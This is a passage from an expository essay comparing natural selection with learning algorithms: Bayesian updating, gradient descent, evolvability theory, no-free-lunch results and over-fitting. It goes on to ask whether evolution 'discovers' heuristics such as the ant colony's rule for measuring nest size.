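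Their Bayesian learner stored its estimate separately from the population. At each step, it calculated the mix of As and Bs that would make the next birth and death most informative, set the population to that mix, observed the birth and death, and updated its estimate with Bayes' rule. As the probability it assigned to A being fitter rose, it settled on a mix of 734 As and 266 Bs.

Averaged over 12,000 trials, the learner became confident after about 100 steps and the population after about 10,000. Selection is slow here partly because it makes A more common, and once nearly everyone is an A, most births and deaths replace one A with another and reveal little. The learner's confidence fluctuated widely, while the population's was much steadier. Miller-Dickson and colleagues suggest that this slower, steadier change may protect a population from settling too early on the wrong variant.

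The comparison favors the learner, which knew in advance that there were only two possibilities and how large the fitness difference was, and could reset the population at any time. The steps were also single births, so 10,000 of them in a population of 1,000 amount to only about ten generations. In that time the population had also replaced nearly all its members with the fitter variant, while the learner had only identified it. Still, the result shows that selection is not the most efficient way to extract information from an environment, even in a very simple case.

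### How blind mutations can follow a slope

A model needs mutation to include new variants. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a simple form of mutation and selection behaves, on average, like gradient descent. Their procedure repeatedly makes a small random change to every parameter of a neural network and checks the loss. It keeps the change if the loss has not risen, and otherwise keeps it with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows.

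The argument is easiest to follow with a single parameter. Let σ be the typical size of a mutation and β the strength of selection, so a mutation that raises the loss by d survives with probability e^(−βd). Suppose the loss increases with the parameter, with slope g.

1. Over a short distance the loss is almost a straight line, so a mutation of size ε changes it by about g × ε.
2. Mutations to the left lower the loss, so they all survive.
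3. Mutations to the right raise it, so each survives with a probability of about 1 − βgε.
4. If every mutation survived, the moves to the left and right would cancel out. Selection removes some of the moves to the right, and this shifts the average to the left by βg times the average of ε² over that half of the mutations, which contributes σ²/2.

The average step, counting each rejected mutation as a step of zero, is therefore

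−(βσ²/2) × g.

Gradient descent also moves a parameter by a negative number times the slope. Here that number, the learning rate, is βσ²/2.

In the earlier example of gradient descent, where the parameter had to move from 1 to 3, the slope at the start was −16. With σ = 0.01 and β = 1, the average step is 0.0008 towards the answer, while a typical mutation is more than ten times as large, so the first few mutations will look random. But the average steps add up in proportion to the number of mutations, while the random movement grows only with its square root. After about 160 mutations, the movement towards the answer becomes the larger of the two.

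If selection is so strict that no harmful mutation survives, the average step is about 0.4σ downhill, no matter how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues show that this corresponds to gradient descent with steps of fixed length.

They checked the theory by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a deep network with 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 separate runs of mutation and selection was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. With weaker selection, individual runs of a smaller network looked little like gradient descent, but their average was still close. The average no longer matched gradient descent when the mutations were too large.

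This result bears on where heuristics come from because the mutations are blind. No step calculates a slope, and a mutation is as likely to go uphill as downhill. The movement follows the slope only because selection keeps more of the mutations that go the right way. Cziko counted gradient descent as a process in which the environment shapes a system directly, without trial and error. The proof shows that trial and error can have nearly the same average result as gradient descent, though it does not contradict his account of how gradient descent works.

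The proof assumes that mutations are small, that small changes to the parameters have small effects, and that the loss is a fixed function of the parameters. It describes a single network changing over time rather than a population. The closest biological counterpart is a population in which each mutation either spreads to every member or disappears before the next one arises. Real populations often contain many competing variants at once, and a mutation cannot be smaller than a change of one DNA letter. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated evolutionary procedures, such as those in which networks in a population interact or change structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

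Variation could also follow the fitness gradient. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2021) calls random mutation "zeroth-order" learning, because it does not improve fitness on average before selection acts. In "first-order" learning, offspring differ from their parents in a direction that tends to raise fitness.

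First-order learning could be simple. Suppose each organism develops as type 1 or type 2 with equal probability, and type 2 leaves three times as many offspring. Three-quarters of the next generation will then have a type 2 parent. If lineages keep a record of their ancestors' types, the surviving lineages' records will contain about three times as many 2s as 1s. An organism that shifts its own probabilities slightly towards the frequencies in its ancestors' record will therefore tend to improve them, without sensing the environment or communicating with others. In simulations, populations that did this found the best strategy faster than populations with random mutation.

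This would be guided variation, and it works because failed lineages have left no records. The same survivorship bias misleads the gambler who receives ten correct predictions from the con man, but here past success does predict future success. Nakashima and Kobayashi suggest that chemical marks on DNA, or learned traditions, could carry the record. They prove that such a mechanism would work, but they don't show that any species has one.

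### Which rules can evolve

Natural selection can follow a fitness gradient only where one exists. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who had earlier founded a mathematical theory of learning, studied which mechanisms could evolve in realistic populations and periods of time. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) covers mechanisms that respond to many conditions at once. For example, whether a cell makes a protein may depend on which of n other proteins are present.

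Every combination of conditions has a best response. A mechanism's performance is the share of situations, weighted by how often they occur, in which it gives the best response, minus the share in which it does not. A mechanism that is right 90% of the time has a performance of 0.8, and one that guesses has a performance of about 0.

In Valiant's model, the number of variants per generation, the number of generations and the number of experiences with each variant may grow as a fixed power of n, such as n², but not exponentially. If n is 100, n² is 10,000, which is a feasible population size, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The limit on experiences rules out reliable selection for tiny advantages, because chance alone typically shifts the average of 10,000 experiences by about 0.01, which can hide a smaller difference.

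Selection also depends only on each variant's total performance, not on the results of individual experiences, much as an animal's number of offspring depends on the sum of its good and bad decisions. Valiant calls a class of best responses evolvable if some system of mutation can approach any response in the class, from any starting point, within these limits.

Valiant proved that some useful rules are evolvable. Suppose a cell should make an enzyme only if signals 1 and 4 are both present, and each signal is present half the time, independently of the others. A cell that responds to signals 2 and 3 instead has a performance of 0.25. If a mutation replaces signal 3 with signal 1, performance rises to 0.5, and if another replaces signal 2 with signal 4, it reaches 1. With n possible signals, there are only about n² ways to add, remove or swap one, so a population of feasible size can try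 them all. Valiant showed that such a path exists for any list of required signals, under the same assumptions about how often signals are present.

Now suppose the cell should make the enzyme only if an odd number of signals from some list are present. This rule is called a parity function. If the list consists of signals 1 and 4, the cell should make the enzyme when exactly one of them is present. A cell that responds to signal 1 alone is right when signal 4 is absent and wrong when it is present, so its performance is 0. Any other wrong list also gives a performance of 0, even if it is missing only one signal. A cell with 49 of the 50 correct signals does no better than a cell with none, so selection cannot favour it.

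Cleverer variants would not help much. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, gives a short proof that each trial can rule out very few of the 2ⁿ possible lists. If the population can detect correlations of 0.01, a variant that shows no correlation rules out at most about 20,000 lists. With 100 signals, ruling out all the wrong lists would take more than 10²⁵ trials.

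Yet parity functions are easy to learn from individual cases. If two situations differ only in signal 7, and the right response differs too, signal 7 must be on the list. Even when situations occur at random, each one gives an equation about which signals are on the list, and an ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations finds the list from not many more than n cases. Natural selection can't do this because it has no access to individual cases, not because parity functions are complicated.

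Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that Valiant's model is equivalent to a restricted form of machine learning called correlational statistical query learning. The learner proposes rules and receives only an approximate score for how well each rule's answers correlate with the right ones, without seeing any examples. Such a learner can do whatever an evolving population can, since the score is the same as performance in Valiant's model. Feldman also proved the converse, that for any such learner one can design a system of mutation that achieves the same result.

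As Reyzin explains the definition, mutation can be any efficient random procedure, so the theorem allows mutation systems designed to be far more elaborate than the copying errors of DNA. If a class is not evolvable even then, that is strong evidence that selection on total performance cannot produce it reliably, but showing that a class is evolvable does not show that any real genome mutates in the way required. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) notes that few studies had tested whether evolvable classes actually evolve under simulated conditions, and its simulation supported the known results.

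Some of the theorems concern rules that resemble known heuristics. A decision list goes through conditions in order and gives an answer as soon as one applies, much like Take The Best. A linear separator weights all the clues and adds them up, as regression does. Whether selection can find such a rule depends on the environment as well as on the rule. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) reports that no single system of mutation can evolve either kind of rule in every possible environment, even to slightly better than chance. But *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) reports that decision lists can evolve, without performance ever falling along the way, when all combinations of conditions are equally common.

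Evolvability also depends on how success is scored. If mechanisms can give graded responses, and the score penalizes small errors less than large ones, more classes of functions are evolvable than under a score that counts only right and wrong answers. Graded scoring seems closer to much of biology, where producing slightly too much of an enzyme is usually better than producing none. Parity functions are not evolvable under either score.

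Reyzin describes Kanade's result that a population that recombines genes through sex can carry out many queries in parallel, which can greatly reduce the number of generations it needs. The population still makes only a feasible number of queries in total, so recombination does not make parity functions evolvable.

Valiant thinks evolution reaches complicated mechanisms in stages, and that each stage makes new targets evolvable. Suppose a cell already has a circuit that evolved for some other use and switches on when exactly one of signals 1 and 4 is present. The cell can then compute the parity of those two signals by responding only to the circuit's output. This is a mathematical version of Stein and Lipton's point about half-wings. It doesn't explain why the circuit existed, and Valiant calls the match between earlier results and later needs "serendipitous".

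### Why structure in the world matters

Selection does no better than chance on some problems, such as learning parity functions. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, show that every search method has such problems, and that each method does exactly as well as chance on average when all possible problems are weighted equally.

To see why, suppose there are three possible rules for finding food, and each either works or does not. There are then eight possible worlds, from one where no rule works to one where they all do. An animal can try two different rules. Whether it chooses the second by building on success, by avoiding failure or at random, it will find a working rule in six of the eight worlds. The first trial gives no useful guidance because, whatever its result, the second rule works in exactly half of the worlds consistent with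 that result.

The same reasoning applies to generalisation. If an animal has tasted three kinds of berry, a fourth kind is poisonous in half of the possible worlds and safe in the other half. No method of predicting the fourth from the first three is right in more than half of those worlds.

Newell and Simon made the same point informally when they said that no search could beat chance if solutions were scattered at random. The theorems do not imply that natural selection is useless, because our world is not a random sample from all conceivable ones. Similar berries often contain similar chemicals, and small changes to a genome often have small effects. A scout ant can measure a nest because the geometry of crossing lines is the same in every flat crack.

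The theorems imply that the process that produced evolved heuristics cannot explain them by itself. If selection finds good rules more often than chance would, it must be because rules similar to good ones tend to be good too, and because later conditions resemble earlier ones. In a world where similar berries usually had opposite effects, an animal that generalised from one berry to the next would do worse than one that guessed.

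### Over-fitting in evolution

Selection acts only on conditions that have occurred, so a population can become adapted to accidents of its past. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015) simulated this for the development of an organism's body. Each simulated organism had a network of genes that turned a starting pattern into an adult form. The adults looked a little like insects and had four parts, such as front wings. Each part had two working versions, so there were 16 possible working forms.

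The researchers selected for only three of the 16 forms, switching from one to the next at regular intervals over 24 million generations. They then gave the evolved networks random starting patterns to see which adult forms they tended to produce. A network that had only memorised the selected forms would produce those three, while one that had generalised would also produce the other 13.

The forms the networks produced depended strongly on how often the target changed. When it changed about every two generations, the networks produced a single compromise form that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, they produced only the first target. When it changed about every 40,000 generations, they produced all three targets and, less often, three new forms from the set of 16. The networks did not produce all 16 forms at any switching rate.

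In simulations with a moderate rate, the networks at first became better at producing both the targets and the unfamiliar forms. Later they kept improving on the targets but became worse at the unfamiliar forms. Machine learning models show the same pattern when they overfit, with training error continuing to fall while test error starts to rise.

Kouvaris and colleagues then tried remedies from machine learning. Adding random noise to the targets delayed the over-fitting. Penalising strong connections between genes stopped it from getting worse. Penalising the number of connections worked best, and the networks came to produce all 16 forms, although selection had never favoured 13 of them. When that penalty was nearly twice as large, the networks learned nothing.

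None of this involved foresight. The four parts of the body varied independently across the 16 forms, and the penalty removed connections that tied one part to another. Once the networks had learned to make each part separately, they could produce every combination. The no-free-lunch theorems suggest that the same penalty would be harmful in other conditions, for example if front wings were useful only with a certain kind of back wing. The simulation shows that evolved development can generalise, but it doesn't show how often this happens in nature, because the researchers chose targets that suited the penalty.

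Stein and Lipton's examples of "genetic heuristics" did not show that useful variants arise more often than harmful ones. In the simulation, the mutations were blind, but the evolved networks turned them into working bodies much more often than an unevolved network would have. The penalised networks also adapted faster to unfamiliar targets. Blind variation and selection can thus produce guided variation in bodies without changing which mutations occur in DNA. This is closer to Lenat's idea than the evidence from bacteria is, although it is only a model.

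Rappeport and Nitzan found that selection can limit complexity even without a penalty for it. Their simulated organisms received a cue, such as a temperature, and responded according to a formula. The formulas had up to nine adjustable numbers, and organisms with more of them were more complex. Fitness depended on how close the response was to the ideal, plus some noise. There was no mutation, so selection could only favor some of the 2,000 random organisms that each level of complexity began with over others.

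In any one generation, the fittest organism was usually one of the most complex, but the organisms that dominated after many generations were usually about as complex as the formula for the ideal response. One of the most complex organisms always happened to suit the latest cue and noise, but it was seldom the same one as before. If a type of organism has fitness 2 in one generation and 0.4 in the next, its numbers fall to 0.8 times what they were, so it loses to a type with a steady fitness of 1. The researchers call this drawback of complexity "overfitness".

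They also found that simple organisms had an advantage at first, because selection takes time to find the best of the complex ones. If the ideal formula changed often enough, the advantage became permanent, and organisms simpler than the ideal response took over. With small neural networks in place of simple formulas, the trends were similar, but the organisms' complexity matched the environment's less closely.

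The two simulations led to different conclusions about whether over-fitting needs a special remedy, probably because their organisms had different experiences. Rappeport and Nitzan's organisms faced a new random cue in every generation, so chance effects tended to average out. The organisms of Kouvaris and colleagues faced the same three targets repeatedly, so they had no evidence that the other 13 forms were possible.

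Rappeport and Nitzan's result suggests another reason that animals might use simple rules. Biologists often point to the resources a large brain needs, but this model puts no such penalty on complexity, and simple rules can still outcompete complex ones, especially where conditions keep changing. This is the evolutionary counterpart of Take The Best's success with small samples. The model leaves out much that could favour complexity, including mutation and arms races between species.

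### Whether evolution has a loss function

An obvious objection to all these comparisons is that training lowers a loss, and someone has to choose what it measures, while evolution has no such loss. Part of the objection is that nobody decided reproduction should count. That part is weak, because a procedure can lower a number whether or not anyone chose it, just as water runs downhill without anyone having chosen the height of the ground.

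A more serious difference is that a loss function gives each set of parameters a fixed score, whereas an animal's fitness can depend on what other animals do. Suppose some birds call out when they find food and others keep quiet and listen. If a share g of the birds call, let a quiet bird's fitness be 1 + 2g and a caller's be 0.5 + 2g, since calling takes effort. Quiet birds always do better than callers, so selection makes them spread. As they do, the population's average fitness falls steadily, from 2.35 when 90% of the birds call to 1 when none do.

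In other cases, no function could serve as the loss. If there are three strategies and each beats the next, as in rock, paper, scissors, their shares of the population can cycle forever. Any function of those shares has the same value when the population returns to an earlier state, so it cannot have fallen throughout the cycle.

Such cases also undermine the comparison with Bayes' rule. The replicator equation still holds in each generation, but the "evidence" depends on the current share of each type in the population. It is as if the accuracy of the doctor's blood test changed with the doctor's opinion.

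The reply is that many problems stay fixed for long enough. When each variant's fitness is constant, the population's average fitness can only rise or stay the same. A theorem by Ronald Fisher links the speed of this increase to how much fitness varies within the population. For rules A, B and C, the average rises from 1.26 to about 1.37, an increase equal to the variance of fitness divided by the average (0.144 / 1.26). When fitnesses are constant, the negative of average fitness behaves like a loss.

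The ant's way of measuring a nest is probably close to this case. The area of a crack in a rock doesn't depend on how many colonies measure it well, though competition for the best cracks could affect how much a colony gains by measuring accurately. The bird calls are far from this case. So the objection succeeds against the claim that evolution as a whole minimises a loss, but we can still use the mathematics of optimisation to study how selection shaped a particular rule for dealing with the physical world.

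### What a shared equation can prove

If two processes obey the same equation, any theorem that follows from it is true of both. Rappeport and Nitzan could therefore predict from learning theory that selection would limit complexity, and Valiant could use a result about machine learning to show that parity functions will not evolve. These conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions, whether or not evolution "really" learns.

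Two processes can follow the same equation without being the same kind of process. Suppose someone keeps 50%, 30% and 20% of their savings in three accounts, which grow over several years by factors of 1, 1.2 and 2. The new shares will be 39.7%, 28.6% and 31.7%, the same as for the three rules and the doctor's three hypotheses, but this growth involves no weighing of evidence. The replicator equation applies to anything that multiplies at different rates, so applying it to evolution does not show that evolution reasons or makes discoveries.

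Different mechanisms can also produce the same average result. In Whitelam and colleagues' experiments, one program calculated the slope for every parameter, and the other made random changes and kept some of them. No one could have told from the averaged networks alone which program produced them.

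## Whether natural selection discovers the heuristics it produces

Some biologists doubt that evolution searches, let alone discovers anything. In *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search*, Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues (2012) report a discussion in which a group of mostly behavioural biologists tried to define search. They could not agree on a one-sentence definition, so they listed the components of search: a goal, uncertainty about where the goal is, a way of changing position that is adapted to finding it, and often a rule for when to stop. "Position" need not mean a place, since a driver can search for the time of day when parking is easiest. Leafing through a book for a passage counts as search, but looking it up in the index does not, because the index removes the uncertainty. Wind that piles sand on the sheltered side of a dune is not searching either, because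 its movement is not adapted to putting sand there.

The group hesitated to call evolution a search because it has neither a searcher nor a well-defined goal. They had no such doubts about the evolutionary algorithms that engineers use to design turbine blades, because someone writes those programs to reach a particular goal.

Fitness gives evolution a test, but Hutchinson and colleagues mean something more by a goal. For them, a behaviour's goal is its function, or whatever natural selection adapted it to do. A bird that turns over leaves has the goal of finding worms, even if it has no idea what it is doing, because its ancestors got food that way. Natural selection has no goal of this kind, because no earlier round of selection shaped it to produce well-adapted organisms.

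We can still talk as if evolution had a goal. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* describes an approach, with roots in Kant, that treats talk of purposes in nature as a useful shorthand for histories of mutation and selection too complicated to spell out. "Evolution aims at fitness" is then harmless if we could replace it with an account of which variants left more offspring. But using this shorthand does not show that evolution meets a definition that requires a real goal.

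Evolution has a test but no goal, so whether it counts as a search depends on whether a search needs a goal or only a test. The wider definition, in which a search generates candidates and keeps some according to a test, includes evolution but excludes the dune, because the wind does not generate new kinds of sand. It also fits human inquiry better. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch describes trying to understand something as a search with no predetermined objective, because people invent and revise their objectives as they go. Unlike evolution, though, people have some objective at each moment.

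### Meno's problem

The dispute about search may matter less than it seems to, because we can find something without looking for it. Robert Pallbo made this point about evolution in a 1997 article in *Evolution and Cognition* on the puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. Meno asks Socrates how he will look for something when he does not know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he came across it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people have no need to search for what they already know, and cannot search for what they do not know because they do not know what to look for.

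People can often escape the dilemma because they know something about what they want, as someone who has lost their keys knows what the keys look like. But no ancestor of the ants had a description of a good measuring rule. Pallbo calls the evolutionary version "Darwin's dilemma" and asks how something can adapt to an unknown environment if it does not know what to adapt to.

Selectionists answer that natural selection can produce heuristics without foresight or understanding. Blind variation produces variants regardless of their usefulness, so nobody has to know where to look. Variants that fit their surroundings leave more descendants, whether or not anyone recognises their success. Each round of variation starts from the latest survivors, so small changes can add up to an adaptation that no single change could have produced.

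Pallbo thinks the puzzle arises only if we imagine knowledge as something that a separate knower has to find and manage. A bug whose colour matches its background carries information about that background in its body, but nothing inside the bug consults this information. Pallbo admits that this view avoids the puzzle instead of solving it. Avoiding it is reasonable for bugs, but the view leaves out the case that bothered Meno, in which a person wants to learn something and has to judge whether they have succeeded.

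Pallbo tries to extend the answer to people. Evolution tests new variants only once per generation, which is too slow to explain learning, so he proposes that the random background activity of neurons provides variation within a lifetime. In his model of how a brain detects movement, a moving object makes some neurons more excitable, but not enough to make them fire. Random activity then makes a few of them fire, and they pass the activity on to their neighbours in one direction. If the object is moving in that direction, the neighbours are excitable too and the signal spreads; otherwise it dies out.

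The model shows how noise can help produce a correct perception, but the one-way connections between the neurons already contain much of the answer. Pallbo argues that experience can build such connections. He cites experiments in which researchers redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the neurons there developed responses typical of vision. The experiments are good evidence that the brain adapts to its input, but they do not show that it adapts by selecting from random activity.

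### Knowledge without a knower

If nobody has to recognise a success, perhaps knowledge can exist without anyone being aware of it. *Without Miracles* quotes a sentence in which Campbell came close to this view, attributing "all genuine increases in knowledge" and all increases in fit to the environment to the same process. Popper is more explicit in two talks from the 1980s in *All Life is Problem Solving* (2001), where he argues that adaptation is a kind of knowledge and that all organisms have knowledge. On this view, an apple tree that prepares to drop its leaves expects the seasons to change, although it understands nothing.

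Popper answers the objection that attributing knowledge to animals and plants is only a metaphor. He points out that we speak literally of a dog's nose because it and the human nose both come from the nose of a common ancestor. When a dog waits at the door for its owner at six o'clock, the process in its brain may likewise share an ancestry with human expectation, so "the dog knows" could be literally true. The argument is much weaker for apple trees, which have no brains and whose seasonal chemistry has no such link to human thought.

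Popper has other arguments that apply more widely. People have knowledge they are unaware of, as when someone expects one more stair and notices the expectation only when they stumble. Perception also depends on knowledge that it did not supply. A goose that sees a fox has learned about a passing event, but its eyes are useful only because of general facts it did not learn by looking: there is regular daylight, some visible things are dangerous, and an animal that spots danger early enough can escape. Similarly, the ant's rule suits flat cracks before a particular scout has measured one.

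Popper (1968) had argued earlier, in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, that knowledge can exist without anyone who knows it. He imagines a computer that prints books of logarithms to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the books, but nobody ever looks at many of the figures. He says the tables contain knowledge anyway because someone could understand them, just as a bird's nest is still a nest if no bird ever lives in it.

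The ant's rule would pass this test, since biologists came to understand it. But the shape of a dune would pass too, because a geologist can use it to work out which way the wind blows. A better reason to count the tables and the ant's rule as knowledge is that they solve a problem, while the dune's shape does not.

Popper also holds that much of our knowledge must be true, since otherwise we could hardly have survived as a species. The philosopher Lewens objects that Popper gives no convincing reason to think that being adapted is related to being true. The objection also applies to evolved rules, since hiding at every rustle can spread even if most rustles are harmless. We should therefore credit a lineage with know-how rather than true beliefs.

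### Reasons that nobody thought of

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also thinks that evolved behaviour can be clever without anyone understanding it. *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) recounts his best-known example, a bird that nests on the ground and pretends to have a broken wing when a predator approaches. The reason for the display is that the chicks cannot defend themselves and the predator will soon find them, but it might chase an adult bird instead if the adult looked easy to catch. The bird almost certainly does not think any of this, but it is why the behaviour evolved. Dennett says that nobody recognised the reason. He calls such a reason a "free-floating rationale", and he calls the bird's ability "competence without comprehension".

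The best argument for talking about these reasons is that they help us make predictions. Some moths have eye-like spots on their wings. If the spots are there to deceive predators that hunt by sight, we should not expect to find them where the only predators are bats. We can predict this without knowing anything about the moths' genes.

Benzon accepts most of Dennett's account but thinks the term "free-floating rationale" turns a reason into a kind of object. He prefers to say the reason is an idea in an observer's mind that corresponds to a real pattern in how birds, chicks and predators interact. Dennett compares free-floating rationales to centres of gravity, which asteroids had before any physicist thought of the concept. Both accounts lead to the same predictions about birds, so the choice between them matters little for studying birds.

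The more important question is whether natural selection is enough like a mind to discover anything. Dennett writes that selection "discovers" reasons, using quotation marks because selection has no mind, but he still recommends treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) argues that the supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation. This seems right. Someone who wants to stay dry may go out without an umbrella because they wrongly think it will not rain, so we need beliefs to explain their behavior. Selection never makes that kind of mistake, because what survives depends on the actual weather, not on an opinion about it. Without beliefs, selection lacks something a discoverer ordinarily has.

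Dennett thinks that people, like simple animals, can have competence without comprehension. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he believes that most of what people do, including digesting a meal and turning sound waves into meaningful sentences, has reasons that are not their own. A person who understands speech without knowing how their brain does it is therefore in a similar position to an ant that measures a nest without understanding geometry.

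### Explanations

Deutsch thinks the important distinction is between knowledge that explains something and knowledge that does not. He writes that early humans made clothes and campfires using "knowledge that was not in their genes", which implies that genes can contain knowledge. But he reserves "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge.

He argues that people needed such knowledge even to copy each other. Someone who watches an adult make a fire sees them cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To copy this, the observer has to guess what each action is for, because repeating the exact movements would not help much with a different piece of wood.

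The ants' method works because the number of crossings depends on area, and a person who understands why can use the formula for other purposes. For example, if they know the area of a floor and the length of one path, they can count the crossings and calculate the length of the other path. As far as anyone knows, the ants can only use their rule to judge nests. So although they used the method long before Buffon, they did not find everything he found.

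Some admirers of Popper and Deutsch call themselves critical rationalists. One of their online essays, *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anything that can create some knowledge can create any knowledge, and that dogs therefore create none. On this view, a dog that learns to open a box only adjusts a program that evolution produced, and evolution created the knowledge in that program.

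Readers of the essay objected that some animals seem to learn things that are not in their genes. For example, two groups of killer whales catch seal pups by briefly stranding themselves on a beach. Adults appear to teach their young to do this, and killer whales elsewhere do not seem to use the method. A defender of the essay replied that an inherited program can store new information and use it later. But, as one reader complained, if any new behaviour can count as the flexibility of an inherited program, no observation of animals could refute the theory.

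The essay's definition of knowledge as information that solves a problem raises another difficulty, because the way to open a box is information that solves the dog's problem. The dog's lack of understanding can't rule this out as knowledge, because evolution also lacks understanding and the essay says that evolution creates knowledge. The claim that animals create no knowledge therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the ability to create knowledge is all or nothing.

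### Discovery as recognition

On a stricter view, only an agent who recognises what they have found can discover something. This view explains the difference between discovering something and merely coming across it. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, tells the story of Spencer Silver, a 3M employee who accidentally made a weak glue that seemed useless. His colleague Art Fry eventually thought to put it on small squares of paper, which became Post-it notes. It would be odd to say that anyone had discovered how to make removable notes before Fry realised what the glue was good for.

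The history of the word "discovery" only partly supports this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* reports that before the nineteenth century, people used the word for many kinds of new findings, including cures, territories and methods of measuring longitude. A discovery did not need an explanation, since a cure can work without anyone knowing why, but somebody had to notice that the cure worked.

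Sometimes people recognise each improvement without foreseeing where they will lead. Darwin thought that the fantail pigeon began with breeders who preferred birds with slightly larger tails and never imagined what the descendants would look like. Wasserman describes a similar explanation for the f-shaped holes in violins. A study of 470 instruments found that the holes began as simple circles in earlier fiddles and grew longer over several centuries, which made the sound more powerful. The researchers suggest that makers copied the holes imperfectly and favoured louder instruments as models for later ones.

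If this is what happened, on the strict view nobody discovered the f-hole while it was evolving, even though every maker knew a great deal about violins. But makers could also have lengthened the holes gradually on purpose, so gradual change does not prove that the longer holes came from copying errors.

The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "discover", but recognizing a good method also makes a practical difference. Someone who knows they have found one can teach it, look for other uses and stop trying worse methods. Mutation keeps producing variants of a good rule, and most of the variants that have any effect are worse.

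### Who the discoverer would be

If the ants' rule was discovered, we should be able to say who or what discovered it. An ant scout that inherits the rule uses it to find out how large a nest is, but doesn't discover the rule itself. A scout that learned the rule by trial and error would more plausibly have discovered it, and Hutchinson and colleagues count that kind of learning as search.

Wasserman, who follows the psychologist B. F. Skinner, would say that the animal is not the selecting agent even when it learns by trial and error. Edward Thorndike put cats in a box that they could open by pressing a bar or sliding a latch. The cats gradually got out faster, and Thorndike concluded that success had automatically strengthened the right action, without any insight. But the cats tried the actions and kept the ones that worked, which an ant does not do when it inherits a rule.

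The first ant to have the rule would not be a good candidate for its discoverer, because it had the rule by luck, before anything had tested whether the rule worked. There may not even have been a first ant with the rule. Darwin wrote that a breed of animal, like a dialect, can hardly be said to have a definite origin, and the same would be true of a rule that evolved in many small steps.

The ants' lineage has a better claim to having discovered the rule because it once lacked the rule and later had it. Popper thinks living things deserve most of the credit, since they produce every trial and the environment only eliminates the failures. Pallbo gives the environment a larger role, comparing a species, as the biologist Konrad Lorenz did, to a plaster cast shaped by a coin. These accounts emphasise different parts of the same process. Mutations in ants would have produced the variants, and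 the geometry of the nests would have determined which variants measured accurately.

Dennett describes natural selection itself as a "reason finder", but selection does not possess a rule after producing it. Producing a measuring rule in ants does not help it produce anything in oaks. Selection is more like a method than someone who uses one. If a chemist finds a drug by trial and error, we say the chemist discovered it, not that trial and error did.

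Selection is not a dependable method either. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* argues that adaptation would need astronomical computing resources to guarantee even minimally rational heuristics. Adaptation could still often produce good heuristics without that guarantee.

The lineage is therefore the best candidate, and "natural selection discovered the rule" makes most sense as shorthand for "the lineage acquired the rule through natural selection". Anyone who thinks a discoverer must have a mind will reject the lineage too, and conclude that nobody discovered the rule until people studied the ants.

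### Three questions to ask of any search

Much of this disagreement is about what the word "discovery" should mean. It is more useful to ask what a search actually achieved. The debate suggests three questions, although none of the writers discussed here presents them as a list:

1. Was the rule absent from the starting material?
2. Did the search keep the rule because it worked?
3. Does the rule work beyond the cases that selected it?

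A search should not be credited with discovering a rule it started with. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* quotes Campbell making this objection to the Logic Theorist, whose heuristics he called "already achieved wisdom". Pallbo adds that anyone who knows the answer can easily design a search that would have found it, because they can build that knowledge into the design.

However, no search starts from nothing, and selection can only begin with something that already survives and reproduces. Popper imagines scientists creating a simple form of life in a test tube, and points out that it would almost certainly die because there is no reason for it to be adapted to one. Whether a rule was absent at the start therefore depends on which starting point we choose.

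A new rule can also become common without being useful. The outlines of violins changed over the centuries, as their sound holes did, but experts do not believe that the outline affects the sound much. Wasserman describes a study in which most violins by famous makers fell into four groups by shape. One likely reason is that apprentices copied the peculiarities of their masters' instruments.

A rule may also become common because variants that follow it arise more often than others. Gabora argues that when such biases are not negligible, we should attribute the change to them and not to selection. This is too strict, because both may contribute. We should instead ask whether the rule would have become as common if it had not been useful.

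A rule that spread because it worked may still be useless in new cases. Popper emphasises that an adaptation must suit future as well as present conditions, since an organism adapted only to the present would soon die. The con man's run of correct predictions is an extreme example of success that does not extend to new cases.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, Popper would say that knowledge has been gained, and so would Campbell under his broad 1960 definition. Dennett would probably say that selection had "discovered" something, but he would keep the quotation marks unless some mind also represented the reason. Deutsch's distinction lets us call the result knowledge, but understanding it would also require an explanation. The critical rationalists' essay would credit evolution rather than the animal. On the strict view, three yeses are not enough, because someone must also recognise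 what the search has found.

### The ant's rule

It is hard to say whether the ants' rule was absent at the start. It must have been absent at some point, since their distant ancestors had no nests to measure. But a more informative starting point would be an ancestor that already used scent trails to find its way, if there was one. It would have needed only a tendency to reject nests where it crossed its own trail too often, and might already have had that tendency for some other reason.

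The evidence that selection kept the rule because it worked is also incomplete, since nobody has linked accurate measurement to reproduction. If scouts learn part of the rule during their lives, selection may have favoured a general ability to learn instead of this way of measuring.

The evidence that the rule works in new cases is much better. The experimental nests were made of cardboard and microscope slides, which the ants' ancestors never encountered, and colonies still rejected the small ones. The rule works in these nests because paths cross at the same average rate on any flat floor of the same size, whatever the walls are made of.

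The evidence is almost the reverse for the simulated foragers that evolved intermittent search. Campeau and colleagues chose the starting material and the test themselves, so the answer to the first two questions is clearly yes. It is less clear how well the evolved rule would work on other grids without their adjustments.

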